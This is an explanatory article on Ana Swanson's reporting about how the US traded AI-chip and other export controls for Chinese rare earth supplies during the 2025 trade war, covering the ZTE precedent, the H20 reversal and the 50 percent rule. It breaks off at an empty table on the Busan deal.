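# Ana Swanson on Export Controls as Bargaining Chips in the US–China Trade War

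## Ana Swanson's reporting and the rules before 2025

Ana Swanson covers trade and international economics for The New York Times from Washington. In 2025 she reported on a change in how the United States uses export controls, government rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. American officials had long defended the controls on technology for China as national security measures and refused to discuss them in trade talks. During that year's trade war, President Donald Trump's administration began trading them for Chinese supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. By the time Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached the Busan deal in October 2025, the United States had largely abandoned its refusal to negotiate over the controls.

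### A trade reporter in the chip market

Swanson, who comes from Story City, Iowa, spent eight years in China learning Mandarin and writing about business and economics. From 2011 to 2013 she was editor-in-chief of *China Economic Review*, a Shanghai magazine. She then took a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. She focused on China and international economics there, according to UC San Diego's *Ana Swanson*. She later covered trade and the Federal Reserve for The Washington Post. Her first day at the Times was 11 September 2017, according to *NYTimes hires Swanson to cover trade* (Roush, 2017). Trump imposed steel tariffs six months later and his first tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018.

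Swanson covers AI chips as a trade reporter because the office that restricts their sale is in the Commerce Department, and a ban on selling something to China limits trade whatever its motive. In August 2024, she and Claire Fu reported in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* that banned American chips were reaching China. They described a half-mile electronics market in Shenzhen where one vendor promised delivery in two weeks and another spoke of customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A third businessman told them he had just shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed them photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million.

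In an interview for Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024), Swanson discussed how far sellers in the grey market can be trusted. Experts had told the reporters that counterfeiting such advanced products at that scale would be very difficult, though some of the chips might be refurbished older ones. Procurement records provide stronger evidence. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, worked with the Times and searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents. It identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were already on a US list for supporting China's military.

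Swanson and Fu called the overall scale of the trade unclear, and later evidence suggests they had not exaggerated it. US prosecutors have since accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power smugglers bring into China. C4ADS (2026) found that smaller purchases continued too, with Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Its update also covers Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Times has investigated.

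On Marketplace she explained why she thought the ban leaked: "the financial incentives to do this are just incredible and overwhelming." She also relayed the argument of the officials in charge that they were working overtime in a tiny bureau whose whole budget, about $200 million, would buy two fighter jets. She expected the rules to get tighter. A few days later, on 4 September 2024, she discussed the investigation on the Times podcast The Daily. The programme's summary, in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of ana swanson*, presents the subject as military security, with Washington trying to keep China from using the chips to modernise its armed forces. At that point her reporting was about whether the United States could enforce its controls, and did not yet cover the possibility that it might trade them away.

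### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US export controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law and its predecessors limit controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims such as human rights, according to Kate Koren and her co-authors in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

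Most controls apply to particular products. BIS puts an item on a control list, and companies must then apply for a licence to ship it to certain destinations, which the government can refuse. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, gives a modest example from January 2020, when American makers of a type of satellite imagery software began to need permission to sell it anywhere except Canada. BIS can also act faster by notifying a single company by letter that a particular sale now needs a licence. CSIS says these "is informed" letters are normally used as narrow stop-gaps.

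The Entity List names foreign organisations, and a supplier needs a licence to send them any product that falls under US export controls. BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, then had to add dozens of its affiliates by name in August. Swanson and Fu found that executives had got round this company-by-company listing by founding a new company, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. The list has grown quickly. By CSIS's count, BIS added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and about 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get round other controls.

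These controls would do little about AI chips if they covered only exports from the United States, because the chips are made in Taiwan. BIS therefore relies on foreign direct product rules. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment to make a product, that product falls under US jurisdiction, and shipping it from Taiwan to Shenzhen can need an American licence. BIS claimed authority on the same principle over the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls of its own. The rules are hard to enforce. Swanson pointed out on Marketplace that many of the chips never enter the United States on their way through Asia's supply chains, and BIS is a small bureau in Washington that cannot inspect the warehouses where they are held.

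American business does not reject export controls in principle. Sean Stein, who heads the US-China Business Council, called them "really important" in WAMC's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) and described them as a national security check on trade.

### Why chips, and where the H20 came from

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery to make them. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or weapons-related goods, but this one targeted compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. According to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, the rationale was that building leading AI takes very large numbers of these chips and China is not very good at making them. Officials justified the ban on military grounds, arguing that such chips help China's armed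 forces design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and make faster and more accurate decisions.

The same chips have both civilian and military uses. Swanson told Marketplace that the vast majority of the chips Nvidia had sent to China had gone to civilian work such as sorting social media feeds, serving ads and modelling the climate. She had also found previously unreported cases of researchers using them to model underwater explosions and nuclear weapons. A rule cannot easily allow civilian buyers while blocking military ones, especially when China's government aims to merge civilian and military technology. Controls with a military purpose therefore had enormous commercial effects, and Beijing called them economic coercion. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an October 2025 analysis on a national security law site, reports that American allies also began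 to wonder whether Washington was really after commercial advantage.

The ban applied only to chips above certain performance limits, so Nvidia designed less powerful ones that it could still sell to China. After BIS tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20. The limits covered a chip's total computing power and its computing power per unit of area. The H20 had far less computing power than Nvidia's best chips but kept fast memory, which is important when a trained AI model is answering users. Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, described the H20 as the most powerful chip Nvidia could still sell in China. The article followed a Bloomberg report that Chinese regulators were steering AI companies away from the H20 and towards domestic suppliers. The H20 was legal only because it fell below the limits, which BIS could tighten again at any time.

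### Keeping controls out of trade talks

Beijing had wanted for years to bring export controls into trade negotiations, but American officials refused. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, refused most plainly on a visit to Beijing in August 2023. McDonald (2023), in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*, reported that Chinese leaders asked her to reduce controls on technology with possible military uses and to withdraw an order restricting American investment. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." She did agree to exchange information about enforcement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described as a way to reduce misunderstanding of American policy. The South China Morning Post reported that she later told her Chinese counterpart again that national security was not negotiable.

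The reasoning is that if a chip would help an adversary build better weapons, a promise to buy more American soybeans does not make it less dangerous. On this view, a control should change only when the danger does. CSIS gives three reasons to change one: the adversary behaves differently, technology reduces the risk, or a new threat appears. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the same point about AI chips in 2025, telling The Wire China that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation."

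A second reason is that controls usually need allies' cooperation. A control works badly if a Dutch or Japanese company can make the sale instead, so Washington has usually tried to get other governments to restrict the same goods, for years through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on common control lists. Those governments give up sales when they join in. Just Security argues that they will be slower to do so if they suspect Washington may later trade away the same control for a concession that benefits only the United States.

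The argument is strongest for controls with a narrow military purpose and weakens as the purpose widens. According to Just Security, the case for the chip controls widened from slowing China's military to winning a race in AI. A measure that protects an industrial lead looks much like trade policy, so it is harder to explain why trade negotiators may not bargain over it.

### The ZTE exception

Trump used export controls as a bargaining chip in 2018, so CSIS overstates when it writes that they "were never treated as bargaining chips."

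ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had admitted in March 2017 to supplying Iran with networks built from American equipment and to shipping goods to North Korea, and had agreed to $892 million in penalties. BIS also imposed a denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports, but suspended it for seven years on condition of good behaviour. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE told the government it had disciplined the employees responsible when it had in fact paid them bonuses. BIS therefore activated the order on 15 April 2018. Swanson and Paul Mozur reported the cut-off for the Times the next day. ZTE depended on American components, so the order threatened to put it out of business.

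Xi asked Trump personally for relief. On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. According to Bown, Trump overruled the department and brought the ban directly into his trade negotiations with Xi. China demanded action on ZTE in the trade talks of May and June. Inside U.S. Trade's *Bipartisan outcry ensues over use of ZTE as trade chip* reports that 32 Democratic senators objected to the use of national security as a bargaining chip and that Republicans joined the criticism.

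In June, as ZTE accepted a new settlement, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross denied that the administration had made a bargain, insisting that trade was "quite separate and apart from enforcement." William Reinsch, a trade expert at CSIS, told AFP for *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (2018), "It's hard to believe there's no linkage." He noted that Ross had come home from trade talks in Beijing the weekend before with nothing to show for them. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior management, and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors for ten years. The ban ended in July. Congress let the settlement stand, the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018) reported, and by then the trade talks had collapsed and tariffs were going up.

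Trump had therefore already broken with the older practice once, in 2018. But he lifted the punishment of only one company, ZTE, which paid heavy fines in return. He did not change any general rule about what China could buy, and his officials still felt they had to deny the link to trade. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report from June 2025, mentions ZTE as the precedent and notes that officials were open about the link the second time. Another sign came in February 2020, when Trump's own officials were considering a ban on selling jet engines to China and he complained on Twitter of "the always used National Security excuse."

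### What China had to trade

In 2018 Xi had to ask for a favour. Rare earths later gave him something to bargain with.

Rare earths are a group of metals, including neodymium and dysprosium, that manufacturers use to make small, very strong magnets. The magnets go into car motors, aircraft and chipmaking machines, and Fortune lists missiles and radar among the metals' military uses. China does 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining and 90 percent of the refining, according to International Energy Agency estimates that The Wire China cited in early November 2025. The refining share matters more because manufacturers still depend on China if ore mined elsewhere has to be refined there.

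China had used this position before, restricting rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a political dispute. In 2020 it passed an export control law that CSIS describes as closely modelled on the American one, with lists of restricted goods and foreign companies. In 2023 it began to require licences for other materials, including gallium, germanium and graphite. It now had the same legal tools as BIS and, in rare earths, a product at least as hard to replace as an Nvidia chip.

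Controls on chips do harm much more slowly than controls on rare earth magnets. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy the best chips can use weaker ones, or more of them, or go to the market in Shenzhen. It falls behind over months and years. A carmaker that runs out of magnets cannot finish the steering motor, so it cannot sell the car. Using a different magnet generally means designing and testing a different motor. Factories tend to keep small stocks of parts, so running out of a component that accounts for a tiny share of the car's price can stop the line within weeks. Slow licensing by China has the same effect as a ban. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* recounts that some American manufacturers began shutting down operations in 2025 because they lacked rare earths.

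## Rare earths, chip software and the H20, April to August 2025

### Seven rare earths and the Geneva truce

On 2 April 2025 Trump ordered new tariffs on imports from most countries, and over the following week he raised the rate on China twice. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent. China also turned to export controls. On 4 April its Ministry of Commerce and customs administration began requiring licences, under *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

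The rule covers the metals, their alloys and oxides, and some of the magnets made with them. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets, is not on the list, but neodymium magnets that have to work at high temperatures, as in a car motor, need a licence because manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to them. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, much as BIS does for its own controls, and did not mention tariffs or the United States. Because the rule required licences rather than banning sales, Chinese officials could speed up or slow down exports without announcing a new policy. Swanson reported that Beijing paused many shipments when Trump raised tariffs to 145 percent.

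Negotiators met in Geneva and announced a truce on 12 May. Swanson listed several reasons why the administration wanted one, including nervous stock and bond markets and companies' warnings of empty shelves. In her judgment, which she did not attribute to a source, the rare earth restrictions seemed to have put the most pressure on Washington.

Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), the United States dropped the tariff increases of 8 and 9 April and cut the 2 April tariff to 10 percent for 90 days. China made matching cuts and promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The statement does not mention rare earths. The United States understood China's promise to cover them, but China's licensing rule applied to buyers in every country, and China had never called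 it a countermeasure. The United States promised nothing about its own export controls.

BIS set off the first quarrel the next day, 13 May, when it issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that anyone using the chips anywhere in the world ran a legal risk, because they "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls" (quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier). Chinese officials described the guidance more starkly, as a declaration that using Huawei's chips anywhere broke American law, and accused Washington of breaking the Geneva deal.

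The guidance does not look like a bargaining move. It applied existing rules on foreign-made products, and BIS published it while announcing that it would scrap a Biden-era rule on worldwide AI chip sales, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Geneva text did not forbid it. But the guidance gave Beijing a complaint to raise in response to American complaints about magnets.

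### The May suspensions

China delayed export licences without withdrawing from the truce, according to CSIS. In the second half of May, Ford temporarily closed the Chicago factory that makes its Explorer SUV because a supplier had run out of magnets. The Times explained in *Export Controls Are Endangering the Fragile U.S.-China Truce* (2025) that a new car typically has dozens of small motors that need these magnets, for brakes, steering, fuel injectors and power seats. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, accused the Chinese of "slow-rolling their compliance." Trump wrote that China had "TOTALLY VIOLATED" its agreement.

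Some of the delay may have been bureaucratic. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, told Swanson that the new licensing system was cumbersome. She also reported that China seemed to be favouring European companies over American ones, which is harder to attribute to bureaucracy.

On 28 May the Times reported that the administration had suspended some sales to China of jet engine and semiconductor technology, chemicals and machinery. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that this was a response to China's mineral restrictions, according to the extract in AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025). The Commerce Department did not confirm that motive, but it told Reuters that it was reviewing "exports of strategic significance to China" and had suspended some licences in the meantime, AIAA's *U.S.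 Pauses Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* (2025) reports. The affected goods included the engine for the C919, an airliner that China hopes will compete with Boeing.

In a longer article in early June, Swanson again reported, citing people familiar with the decision, that officials had suspended licences for aviation, semiconductor and biotechnology exports. She described this as a response to the rare earth curbs. The administration was also considering adding major Chinese chipmakers and units of the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to the Entity List. Officials at several agencies were hurrying to find rare earths at home, but she noted that an American mine takes an average of 29 years to develop. Daniel Rosen of the research company Rhodium Group told her that a separate supply chain would probably cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars.

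Swanson described the trade conflict as turning into a fight over supply chains, with China challenging an American assumption that only Washington could set rules for companies around the world. The evidence supports her. China's licensing system gave it a say over sales of rare earths and magnets to companies everywhere, just as BIS had long claimed a say over foreign factories that use American technology.

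According to Bloomberg's account in Transport Topics, BIS took six days to tell Synopsys, Cadence and Germany's Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. Engineers need this software, also called EDA software, to design modern chips. Cadence disclosed that BIS had cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use. BIS gave a similar reason for restricting ethane, a component of natural gas that Chinese plants buy in bulk, and loaded tankers sat idle at American ports. The Commerce Department did some of this without telling officials at other agencies who would normally have been involved.

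The official grounds were military, as American export control law more or less requires, but the people who described the decision to reporters said its purpose was to restart magnet shipments from China. The timing and the choice of goods both support the second explanation. American companies had been selling ethane to China for years, and no new military use for it had emerged in the last week of May.

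Ethane was also a poor choice of weapon. Philip Luck, an economist at CSIS, noted that the restrictions made American energy companies halt billions of dollars in planned exports, while Chinese plants could switch to other, more expensive materials. "These controls fail to clear even the lowest bar for an economic weapon," he wrote. Chip design software was a more serious threat, since China has no easy substitute for the leading American programs. But chip designers who lose access to updates can keep working for a while, whereas China's rare earth restrictions had already forced Ford to close a factory.

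### London

After Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, Trump added Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, to the negotiating team. The South China Morning Post took this as a signal that the talks would move beyond tariffs. One Chinese researcher told the newspaper that tariffs would no longer get much of the attention and that "it will be tech" instead.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the exchange on television on 9 June, as the talks began in London. He expected Washington to ease its export controls right after a handshake and China to release rare earths "in volume," Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. He excluded "the very, very high-end Nvidia stuff" from the easing, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Voices Optimism as China Talks Stretch to Day Two*.

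The negotiators reached a handshake agreement in the early hours of 11 June. *New China trade ‘deal’ takes US back to where it started*, a Times account carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2025), cited two people with knowledge of the meetings who said the talks had repeatedly become heated and at times seemed about to collapse. China was expected to loosen its mineral restrictions and the United States its recent technology controls, while tariffs stayed where they were. The Times concluded that the main achievement appeared to be a return to the position of several months earlier. Administration officials replied that the May measures had shown China how much firepower the United States had. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS thought China had shown that it could bear "perhaps actually more pain than the United States."

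Two members of the American delegation described the bargain differently. Lutnick openly described the controls as a response in kind. He told CNBC that when China used rare earths as leverage, the United States had to use leverage of its own, because it was "strong enough to annoy you back equally." He said the measures imposed while rare earths were not arriving would now come off "in a balanced way," according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Greer said the London talks had been entirely about "getting to full compliance" with what was agreed in Geneva, where export controls had not been up for discussion.

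The two accounts can both be true. Greer was describing what the United States wanted from the London talks, and Lutnick was describing how it had pursued that goal. If the Americans withdrew only the controls they had added since Geneva, they gave up nothing they had held in early May, and China did only what Washington thought it had already promised to do. But this defence works only if the May controls had no real security purpose. If Cadence's software posed an unacceptable military risk on 23 May or 29 May, it posed the same risk in July, when magnet shipments had resumed.

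Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a former National Security Council official, wrote that he had no strong view on whether these controls mattered to security. He was more concerned that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls," and that China and others would keep pushing. Some China hawks in Washington told Bloomberg they were relieved that the concessions had been minor but feared larger ones later.

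China's commerce ministry confirmed the details on 27 June. According to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025), China would review and approve applications to export controlled items, and the United States would cancel restrictive measures. China had therefore agreed to issue licences but had kept the licensing system, so it could slow approvals again at any time. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer records that BIS withdrew its letter to Synopsys on 2 July and had also lifted the restrictions on jet engines and ethane by 3 July. BIS left the Huawei guidance in place.

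Magnet shipments to the United States recovered in June to several times their May level, but American weapons makers were still short of them. Reuters' *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand* (2025) reported, citing two people briefed on the talks, that Beijing had not committed to approve the specialised magnets that military suppliers need. Firstpost's *US, China leave issue of military-use rare earths, AI chip curbs unresolved* (2025) reported that Chinese negotiators in London appeared to link progress on these magnets to American limits on AI chips. Easing those limits was a much bigger request than the return of some design software.

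### The H20: from security control to concession

Unlike the May suspensions, the control on Nvidia's H20 was proposed well before the tariff fight. In January, the leaders of the House China committee, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the administration to restrict the chip. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR on 9 April that the industry had widely expected restrictions. Two sources said the White House had put them on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

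The administration still went ahead within days. It told Nvidia that H20 sales to China now needed a licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future." China had announced its licensing rule for minerals on 4 April, before the H20 ban, so the ban cannot have prompted it. A Times article carried by The Japan Times (2025) in July nonetheless presents China's mineral restrictions as a response to both the ban and the tariffs.

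In June, members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration planned to ease China's access to advanced chips. He answered that it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20. He also denied that the London deal was a quid pro quo.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again. The next day Lutnick explained to Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to Malay Mail (2025). Bessent now called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London," Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports. Asked again about a quid pro quo, he said it had all been "part of a mosaic." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also described the decision as part of the overall trade negotiation.

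It is unclear whether the H20 was part of the June bargain. Neither government published a text that mentions it, and Bessent's July account contradicts his testimony a month earlier. His claim about Geneva is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that export controls were not up for negotiation there. The claim about London is just as hard to confirm, because Bloomberg reported, in Transport Topics, that the effective ban on high-end Nvidia chips was not up for negotiation there either, and Firstpost described the limits on AI chips as still unresolved after the talks. If the H20 became part of the magnet deal, it may well have been added only after the London talks.

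There are other possible explanations for the reversal. The Rhodium Group notes that Huang met Trump on 10 July, four days before the announcement. A Times article, summarised in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, described months of lobbying by Huang. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump softens tone on China to secure Xi summit* (2025) cites people familiar with the deliberations, who told Bloomberg that Trump wanted a summit with Xi and had softened his tone to get one. The magnet deal may have been the main reason for the decision or a convenient justification for one that Huang had already won. Either way, cabinet members were now saying publicly that they had traded a security control for minerals, whereas their predecessors had denied any link in the ZTE case seven years earlier.

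### The July letters and the administration's reply

Krishnamoorthi called the decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. He and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pressed Lutnick on it in a letter later that month. Moolenaar also wrote on 18 July, calling the prospect of Chinese companies training AI systems on H20s a "strategic threat," according to S&P Global. He had already argued that the chip played a significant part in the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

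Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reported that twenty national security experts and former officials followed with a letter to Lutnick on 28 July. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser in his first term. They wrote that the April ban had been right and that Lutnick should stand by it. *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales* quotes the letter: "This is not a question of trade. It is a question of national security."

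Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable, and that "They have finally succeeded." He also asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was prepared to trade such restrictions away.

The administration and Nvidia replied that selling the chip was good for the United States whatever China gave in return. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, as Bloomberg reported in TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025). AI developers write their software for a particular maker's chips, and switching to another's takes work. If Chinese companies could buy H20s, they would have less reason to switch, and Huawei would have fewer customers to help it improve its chips.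 Bessent warned that if other countries came to rely on Chinese chips, the result would be a "digital Belt and Road," a reference to China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang said that every civilian AI model should run best on American technology.

This is a serious argument, but officials undercut it with their own statements. Bessent said the H20 could be sold because Huawei already made an equivalent. If so, Chinese buyers had an alternative and would be hard to make dependent. Sacks called the H20 "heavily deprecated," meaning out of date, while Bessent had told Congress a month earlier that it was "a very upper-end chip." The H20 could be well behind Nvidia's best chips and still be very useful to Chinese companies because of its fast memory. If selling H20s was in America's interest anyway, Lutnick had no need to present the sales as something China had obtained in the magnet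 deal.

Under a condition added in August, the administration would allow sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, a step that The Wire China (2025) called a "stunning concession." Ray Wang, a chip researcher at the Futurum Group, traced the licences to the trade truce, and analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) regarded the payment as a one-off product of Trump's negotiations with China. But the administration was also making a trade with the companies, and their payment to the US Treasury does nothing to keep chips out of Chinese military laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that former officials objected to negotiating security decisions for government revenue as well as for trade concessions.

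### A freeze in Washington and doubts in Beijing

The trade talks also seem to have stopped Washington from imposing new controls. In late July the Financial Times reported that BIS had been under instructions for months to avoid tough moves on China, so as not to harm the talks or Trump's chances of meeting Xi. It cited eight people, including current and former officials, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. Such a freeze is difficult to verify, because a rule that BIS never issues leaves no public record. But officials had been planning new controls. Swanson had reported in June on the possible Entity List additions, and Bloomberg had reported that officials were debating how to time a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies so that it would not disrupt the talks.

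The two governments met again in Stockholm at the end of July and extended the truce for another 90 days from 12 August. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), China repeated its Geneva promise on non-tariff countermeasures. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reported on 10 August that Beijing also wanted Washington to relax controls that made it harder for Chinese firms to produce their own AI chips. Gertz had predicted this kind of follow-up request in June. It went further than the H20 because making its own chips would help China stop buying Nvidia's, which might otherwise keep it dependent on an American company.

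Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips had "backdoors" that would let someone track them or turn them off remotely, according to AP's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that officials also asked Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, why they wanted American processors, and advised Chinese companies against buying them. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer in July, expecting demand to exceed supply.

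The regulators may have been protecting Huawei's sales or trying to improve their position before the next round of talks. They also had reason to be cautious, because Washington had banned the chip in April, cleared it in July and could ban it again. One Chinese commentator told Egypt Independent that the reversal only showed why China needed a wholly domestic supply chain, and that relying on chips made at home might be the only way for Chinese companies to get a reasonably secure supply.

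## The 50 percent rule and the Busan deal, September to November 2025

### How the 50 percent rule worked

On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies already on the list. The Financial Times reported that BIS had held back new controls on China over the summer; if so, the extension ended that pause. BIS calls the change the Affiliates rule, but most people call it the 50 percent rule. It took effect immediately, before the public could comment, and also applied to companies owned by those on a separate list of military buyers.

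Until then BIS had used what the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) calls a "legally distinct" standard. The restrictions covered a listed company's branch offices, which are legally part of the company, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them by name. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order American goods through it until BIS found out. BIS had spent years adding such subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Huawei's affiliates in 2019.

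BIS illustrated the new rule with imaginary companies. Company A is on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS will normally refuse. Company B is listed under milder terms, and BIS considers each application on its merits. A owns 35 percent of Company C, and B owns 15 percent. BIS adds the two stakes together, and the total of exactly 50 percent is enough to bring C under the rule. C is subject to A's stricter terms, and would be even if A held 15 percent and B held 35.

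Company C owns half of Company D, so the rule covers D too. A and B together have only a 25 percent interest in D, but BIS treats C as if it were listed and counts C's whole stake. Before 29 September, a supplier with an order from D could check the list, see that D was not on it and ship most ordinary goods. Under the new rule, the supplier had to trace D's owners back to A and B, add up the stakes and apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

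The New York Times' *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths* (2025) cited an estimate by WireScreen, a China-focused data platform, that the 50 percent rule raised the number of China-related parties under Entity List restrictions from roughly 1,300 to more than 20,000. BIS expected the Entity List change to bring in only about 170 extra licence applications a year. Both figures could be right, since many of the subsidiaries may buy nothing American, and a supplier may drop a customer rather than apply for a licence it is unlikely to get.

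The security case for the rule was fairly strong. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said that loopholes had for too long allowed exports that undermined national security. Christopher Padilla, the former export control official who had criticised the H20 decision in July, agreed about the loophole. He told the Times that restricting a company but not its majority-owned subsidiaries "doesn't make a lot of sense," and pointed out that the Treasury already used the same standard for financial sanctions.

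A listed company could still avoid the rule by keeping its stake in another firm at 49 percent, or its executives could found a new company with other people's money. BIS told exporters to treat large minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs, but neither triggered the restrictions automatically.

Exporters complained mainly about having to check who owned their customers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* called the new obligations "eye-popping." An exporter could be liable for an unlicensed sale even if it had not known who owned the buyer. If it knew that a listed company held a stake in the buyer but not how large the stake was, it had to determine the size, find an exemption or apply for a licence. The government's screening list no longer covered every restricted company, and private Chinese companies often disclose little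 about their shareholders. BIS replied that companies should already be doing this work to comply with Treasury sanctions. The Times reported that some technology executives and lobbyists nonetheless described it as onerous or impossible.

### China's controls of 9 October

Ten days after BIS issued the rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials in six notices. A ministry spokesman presented the controls as a response to both the 50 percent rule and the risk of goods being diverted, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

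The April controls had required a licence to export certain rare earths and magnets from China. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) extended the licence requirement to foreign companies' shipments between other countries. The requirement applied to certain magnets, materials used to coat chips, and parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. A Japanese company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a German customer a $1,000 motor with one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets. A second provision covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, even if they fell below that threshold. Both provisions were due to take effect on 1 December.

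The notice also said officials would in principle refuse applications from foreign military users, companies on China's own control lists and subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more. They would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips, machines for making and testing those chips, and AI research with potential military uses. Chip factories outside China would therefore have needed Chinese officials' approval for some of their supplies.

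Much of this was modeled on US rules. The law firm Jones Day (2025) identified Chinese versions of three of them: the foreign direct product rule, which BIS uses to control chips made in Taiwan; the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product becomes subject to control if it contains more than a set share of controlled material; and the 50 percent rule itself. China had never claimed this kind of authority over foreign-made goods containing its rare earths.

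Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likened the controls to aiming "a bazooka at the supply chains" and industry of the whole free world. Washington planned a 100 percent tariff in response but dropped it three weeks later as part of the deal, according to Fortune (2025).

### What each side gave at Busan

Negotiators settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The table combines the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), with MOFCOM's.

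| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
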